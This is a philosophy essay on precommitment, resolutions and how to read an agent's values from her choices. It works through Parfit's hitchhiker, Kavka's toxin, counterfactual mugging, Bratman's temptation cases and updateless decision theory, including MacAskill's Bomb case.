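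A commenter in an online discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma treated a precommitment as part of the agent. Someone who arranges a penalty for her own defection forms, together with the penalty, a system that cooperates, and other people deal with that whole system. If she would have cooperated anyway, she doesn't need the penalty. This view is enough for the other player, who only wants to know what will happen, but it is less useful for finding out what she values. If the ropes count as part of Ulysses, he has a policy of sailing calmly past the Sirens, and locating his values in his counterfactual behaviour would credit him with a steadiness he lacks. To avoid this, we have to treat the ropes as part of his situation and consider what he would do without them.

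### The hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, close to death and with no money on him. A driver who is very good at reading people offers to take him to town if he will pay $1,000 when they arrive. Once they are there, nobody can make him pay. Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, that the driver rescues only people he expects to pay, and that he is right about them with probability p. Then the hitchhiker's prospects in the desert are:

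If he would pay: p × ($1,000,000 − $1,000)

If he would not: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

If the driver's accuracy, p, is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%, it is better to be someone who would pay. If the driver is right 90% of the time, a man who would pay can expect $899,100 and a man who would not can expect $100,000.

In town, paying would only make him $1,000 poorer, because the driver has already rescued him and nothing he does now will change what the driver predicted. Under causal decision theory, he should therefore keep the money. If he foresees that he will do so, he has a strong reason to bind himself to pay while he is still in the desert. If the driver's predictions are 90% accurate, a binding commitment that the driver could see would be worth up to $799,100 to him.

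*You're Not One "You"*, an essay on why decision theorists talk past each other, accepts all this but denies that the man is irrational at any point. It treats the man in the desert and the man in town as separate agents who want different things. Binding himself is then no stranger than making a contract with somebody else. The comparison is useful but fits this case badly, because the man in town is enjoying exactly what the man in the desert bargained for.

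The driver wants to know what the hitchhiker would do in town, which is also what someone who holds the counterfactual answer would ask. If the hitchhiker gets there and keeps the money, he was never someone who would pay, however sincere he felt in the desert. The driver doesn't care whether he would pay out of honesty, out of fear of gossip, or because his bank will send the money automatically. On the interval answer, these cases differ a good deal. If the bank sends the money, the hitchhiker has done nothing in town, and we learn nothing from the payment about how he gets from his reasons to a decision.

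### The toxin

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she has it, she will receive the money tomorrow morning, hours before she is due to drink, and can keep it even if she doesn't drink. Kavka rules out bets, hypnosis and similar tricks.

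She would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, so she has an excellent reason to want the intention to drink. But she can see tonight that she will have no reason to drink, because by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference. To intend to drink, she has to decide to drink. Bratman holds that people who rationally plan to do something at least implicitly suppose that it will be rationally permissible to do it when the time comes. If drinking won't be permissible then, she can't rationally plan to drink. Nor can she plan to change her mind at breakfast, because someone who plans to pour the toxin away doesn't intend to drink it.

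The driver in the desert has to predict the act he rewards, whereas the billionaire rewards her for an intention she already has, regardless of what she does next. If she somehow intended at midnight to drink and later changed her mind, she would get the million without falling ill. On the counterfactual answer, she never had a policy of drinking, so her intention shows little about her except that she could form such intentions. On the interval answer, she made a real decision at midnight, whatever she did afterwards. But the puzzle is awkward for this answer too, because her only reason, the money, counted in favour of intending to drink but not of drinking. It therefore isn't a known reason for the option she chose.

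### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker at least gets his rescue. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the person who has to pay gets nothing at all. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth

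0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability p, being someone who would pay is worth 5,000p − 50 dollars on average, and being someone who would refuse is worth 5,000(1 − p), so the first is better whenever p is above 50.5%. But once the coin has landed tails and she has seen it, she can no longer get the $10,000, and paying just loses her $100.

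*You're Not One "You"* splits a smaller version of this bet among three people. Alice accepts the bet, Bob collects the prize on heads, and Clare has to pay on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, so she wants Clare to pay. Clare cares only about herself and refuses. The essay suggests that a single person before the toss, after heads and after tails may be related in the same way as these three. If so, we can't defend paying by pointing out that people who pay do better on average, because that is Alice's standard, and the dispute is over whether Clare should adopt it. The essay admits that judging everything by Clare's standard would be just as circular.

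This seems right about the averages, but it is less clear that the woman who has seen tails is like Clare. Clare never wanted the bet, whereas the woman remembers wanting it, and seeing tails doesn't by itself make her stop caring how well she chose. If she pays because she still cares, she isn't obviously making a mistake.

### Reasons to follow through

David Gauthier first argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to do the acts that express it. He later defended a narrower test, on which an agent should carry out a plan if she will then do better than if she had never adopted it. Paying the driver passes this test, because the hitchhiker is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than dead in the desert. Drinking the toxin also passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. But an agent who has seen tails in the counterfactual mugging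 should keep her money, because paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never adopted the policy.

Gauthier's later test separates the cases in a way that many people will find natural. Its weakness is that it compares following through with never having committed, which is no longer an option. On the afternoon when she is due to drink the toxin, the woman can have both the million and her health by not drinking, which is better than either outcome the test compares.

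Edward McClennen defends what he calls resolute choice. A sophisticated agent, in his terms, predicts that she will abandon a plan and takes precautions, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A resolute agent keeps to the plan without precautions, and so saves the resources they would take. She isn't acting against her preferences at the time, because adopting the plan has affected what she now prefers. McClennen also wanted a theory of what would be a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman objects that the parties to a bargain must be able to respond to each other, and the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts. A closer comparison would be with the generations who build a cathedral, where later builders continue a plan they share with people they could never have bargained with.

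These arguments are about agents who see their situation clearly, but temptation often changes what a person thinks is best. Bruxvoort discusses a case of Bratman's in which Ann enjoys reading after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and a book to several beers and no book. After her first beer, she briefly prefers a second. She isn't compelled to drink it, and in drinking it she would be doing what she now wants.

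Richard Holton answers that Ann can make a resolution, which he takes to be a pair of intentions, one to have a single beer and another not to let that first intention be deflected. The second intention keeps her from reopening the question while her judgement is unreliable, but it gives her no new reason to stop at one.

Alida Liberman replied that whatever tempts Ann to have another beer also tempts her to reconsider, so the second intention should give way along with the first. Liberman replaces it with a desire not to reconsider, which rests on caring about being an effective agent and is independent of beer. Bruxvoort thinks that temptation can overwhelm this desire as well. Besides, effective people don't keep every resolution. A runner who sticks to her training plan whatever happens is likely to get injured or exhausted. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation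 is to develop a character that isn't tempted.

That is good advice, but it takes years to follow and doesn't help Ann this evening. It also raises a question about where her values are. Suppose Ann keeps her resolution with difficulty, while her neighbour has one beer and never thinks of a second. Like the woman who loved her evenings and the one who followed her mother's rule, they may always act alike at dinner, but for different reasons. To tell them apart by their behaviour, we would need another situation, such as an evening when Ann is too tired to read.

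Bratman doesn't think Ann's problem is only one of strength. He imagines someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that once there he will think it better to have more. If he sticks to one, he acts against his own view at the time, and if he drinks more, he breaks the continuity of his plans. Either way, he seems to fall short of governing himself over time, yet we ordinarily think of willpower as a good example of such self-government.

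He could keep his resolution by making a side bet or by not reconsidering it, but many people reconsider without having made a bet and still keep theirs. He could also notice that his evening view differs from his views before and after, and adjust it to match. But in the evening he thinks those other views are mistaken, so it isn't clear why he should adjust his.

Bratman's own proposal is that such a person also cares about governing his own life over time. If he cares about this enough when he is at the party, then this concern and his resolution together change what he favours overall, so that he now thinks it best to have one drink. Caring only about consistency would not be enough, because it is hard to see why anyone should want his plans to match merely for tidiness, whereas governing one's own life seems worth wanting.

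This proposal gives resolutions limited authority. If his other concerns matter more on a particular evening, he isn't required to keep his resolution. The proposal also doesn't support keeping a plan that he has good reason to drop. A law student who planned to specialise in criminal law would be stubborn to carry on after learning something that gave her conclusive reason to switch to tort law, though she could still keep to her larger plan of earning a law degree.

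In an earlier essay on toxin and temptation, Bratman proposed distinguishing the two cases by asking whether the agent would later regret not having followed through. Ann would regret the second beer afterwards, but nobody would regret having poured away the toxin with the million already in the bank. By this test, the hitchhiker may also keep his $1,000, at least if he cares only about money and has no further dealings with the driver. Anyone who thinks he should pay will see this as a flaw in the test. The test also shows how different the hitchhiker is from Ann, even though both must act against what looks best at the time.

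### Choosing a whole policy at once

Updateless choice tells the agent to pay in both the desert case and the coin case. An agent who chooses in this way picks the policy that was best before her observations came in, and keeps to it afterwards. Let w range over the ways the world might be, P be her probabilities before she observes anything, and U measure how good an outcome is by her standards. An agent who updates on observing s picks the act x that maximises

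Σ_w P(w | s) · U(outcome of x in w)

An updateless agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(outcome of π in w)

In the counterfactual mugging, once she has seen tails, the first formula gives −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. The second still gives $4,950 for a policy of paying and $0 for one of refusing. If she follows the second formula, her policy specifies different actions for heads and tails, but after seeing tails she still gives weight to what would have happened on heads.

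Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in 2009, and the functional decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares is close to it. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses their case of a predictor and two transparent boxes. One box always contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Schwarz thinks that an agent who sees the contents should take both, because that guarantees her $1,000 more. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent, so they conclude that taking one box is rational. The three-person version of the coin toss calls that standard into question.

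One possible answer to the three-person version is that the relevant agent is the woman's decision procedure, rather than the woman before the toss or the woman after it. *notes on can you control the past* holds that a person "in all his glory" can't control the past, but that his decision procedure can control the future in front of each of its instances. A predictor who works out what the woman would do on tails may be running the same procedure she will run if the coin lands tails. This explains how a single answer can settle both whether she pays and what the predictor expects. But a selfish Clare would still ask why someone who has seen tails should care about an instance that faced heads, and the answer doesn't explain that.

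The philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case is the hardest one for updateless choice. A woman has to take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see a bomb inside that will burn her to death if she does. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take Right. If it had predicted that she would take Left, it would have put no bomb there. It made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from what she does.

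Consider the two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb in Left. With a policy of taking Right, she will almost certainly see the bomb and pay $100. With a policy of taking Left, she will almost certainly find the box empty and pay nothing, but with probability 10^−24 the predictor will have made a mistake and she will burn. If she measures the badness of this death in dollars as D, Left is the better policy whenever

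D × 10^−24 < 100

So under updateless choice, she should take Left even though she can see the bomb, unless she thinks burning to death is worse than losing $10^26.

Most people find this absurd. Defenders of updateless choice can reply that we should judge the policy, and that an agent with the policy of taking Left will almost never face the bomb. But the woman in the story is facing it. Defenders can instead give up the claim that taking Left is rational, and treat updateless choice as a theory of what it would have been good to commit to. Everyone agrees that people can benefit from binding themselves to act badly later, for example to deter a blackmailer who threatens only those he expects to pay. This second defence seems better, since the arithmetic about the policies is correct and the bomb doesn't change it. But it has a serious drawback, because if taking Left is irrational when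 the time comes, the woman who takes it is more like Ulysses tied to the mast than like someone making up her mind.

Schwarz describes a future self who would no longer decide on the basis of her information and goals at the time, but would "simply execute your plan". If the woman with the bomb is like this, her earlier policy binds her from within like a rope. It has settled what she will do, although nothing outside her prevents her from taking Right. On the interval answer, she enacts her commitment if she still weighs the bomb against keeping to her policy and takes Left, with dreadful consequences. If she can no longer weigh them, she only carries it out.

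### One decision and many acts

Updateless choice also raises a problem for anyone trying to work out an agent's values from its individual acts. Suppose an observer sees the woman hand over $100 after the coin lands tails, but doesn't know about the $10,000 she might have won. He may think she is generous, or afraid, or doesn't care about money. If he later sees her pick up a $20 note, no utility function that depends only on how much money she has will fit both acts, even though her policy expresses only an ordinary desire for money.

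A commenter on *You’re Not One “You”* concluded, more radically, that there is no reason to expect an updateless agent's preferences to take the form of expected utility. Arguments for maximising expected utility rely on coherence between an agent's decisions. An updateless agent makes only one decision, which is to adopt a policy, and all its later acts result from that, so there is no other decision for it to be coherent with.

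The economist Mark Machina gives an example of what such preferences could be like. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. No expected utility function over who gets the treat can represent this preference. If giving it to the girl has utility g and giving it to the boy has utility b, then the toss has utility (g + b) / 2, which can't be higher than both. Suppose the girl wins the toss. If the mother then chose afresh, she would again rather toss the coin than give the girl the treat, and she might go on tossing forever. She avoids this if she chooses only once, adopting the policy of tossing the coin and then giving the treat to the winner.

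A utility function does fit the mother's choices if we count "the girl gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the girl just gets the treat" as different outcomes. This seems natural, since the mother cares about fairness. But the function now applies to how the whole policy turns out, so we couldn't discover it by looking only at who ends up with the treat.

The commenter didn't think this settled the question in favour of updateless choice. Some coherence between an agent's acts seems desirable in itself, even if it needn't take the form of expected utility, and an agent whose acts cohere only because of one original decision may lack it. Theories that recommend updateless choice usually state it with an expected utility formula, as above. The argument shows that they need a separate reason for using that formula, but it doesn't show that using it is a mistake.

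The counterfactual answer is compatible with this, since it doesn't need a utility function. But the coin case shows how misleading a few acts can be. To understand why the woman paid on tails, an observer has to know what she would have received if the coin had landed heads.

### Untested commitments and changes of mind

On the counterfactual answer, if no offer ever threatens the woman's dinners with her children, whether she values them as she claims depends on what she would have done if one had. If an offer does arrive and she accepts it, the answer implies that she never had the value, at least not as strongly as she claimed. This verdict looks harsh. It could be softened because the offer may have changed or masked what she cares about, or because her policy may only set the probability that she refuses. Suppose that people who really put dinner first refuse such offers 95% of the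 time, that others refuse 30% of the time, and that we initially think she is equally likely to belong to either group. If she accepts the first offer, the chance that she really puts dinner first falls to about 7%. But if she refuses ten offers before accepting one, the odds are still more than 7,000 to 1 that she does. So a failure shows that she never had the value only if having it would have guaranteed that she refused.

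On the interval answer, if a contract prevents her from leaving A, she enacts nothing when the offer comes, because she couldn't have done otherwise and so took no step from her reasons to a decision. She may still have the value, and she may have shown it when she signed the contract. The more she gave up by signing, the stronger the evidence. Ulysses likewise made a decision when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, but he would make the opposite decision while the Sirens sing. The interval answer doesn't determine which decision has more authority. It needs something like Frankfurt's idea of what a person wants to be moved by.

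Changes of mind raise different difficulties. Suppose the hitchhiker reaches town, learns that the driver had disabled his car to sell him the rescue, and refuses to pay. The interval answer easily explains this. He has a new known reason, and the same regard for fair dealing that would have led him to pay an honest driver now leads him to refuse. The counterfactual answer gives the same result, because "pay honest drivers and refuse dishonest ones" is a good policy. An updateless agent might adopt it too, since drivers who could foresee the refusal would have nothing to gain from disabling cars.

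An agent's values are harder to identify when his reason might be an excuse. Another hitchhiker refuses to pay because the driver took a slightly longer route. He may sincerely believe that this cancels his debt. As Bruxvoort points out, temptation presents people with reasons, so he may find nothing in his own thinking that distinguishes this from an honest change of mind. We might not find anything either if we looked only at this decision. How he would behave in other situations is better evidence here. If he would also have refused because the car was too hot or the driver talked too much, then he was never going to pay, and the route was only the first complaint he thought of.

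Some people change their minds without any new reason. Bratman discusses Sartre's young man, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks neither course is better, but also that the two are not equally good. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision rests on something he values, and he governs himself when he makes it. But by switching, he governs himself less well over time than he would have by keeping to his first choice. On the free-choice reading of the interval answer, he committed himself to his mother and then to France, and his values changed when he did. On the counterfactual answer, his values may not have changed at all, since he may have been disposed all along to choose either one and then doubt it.
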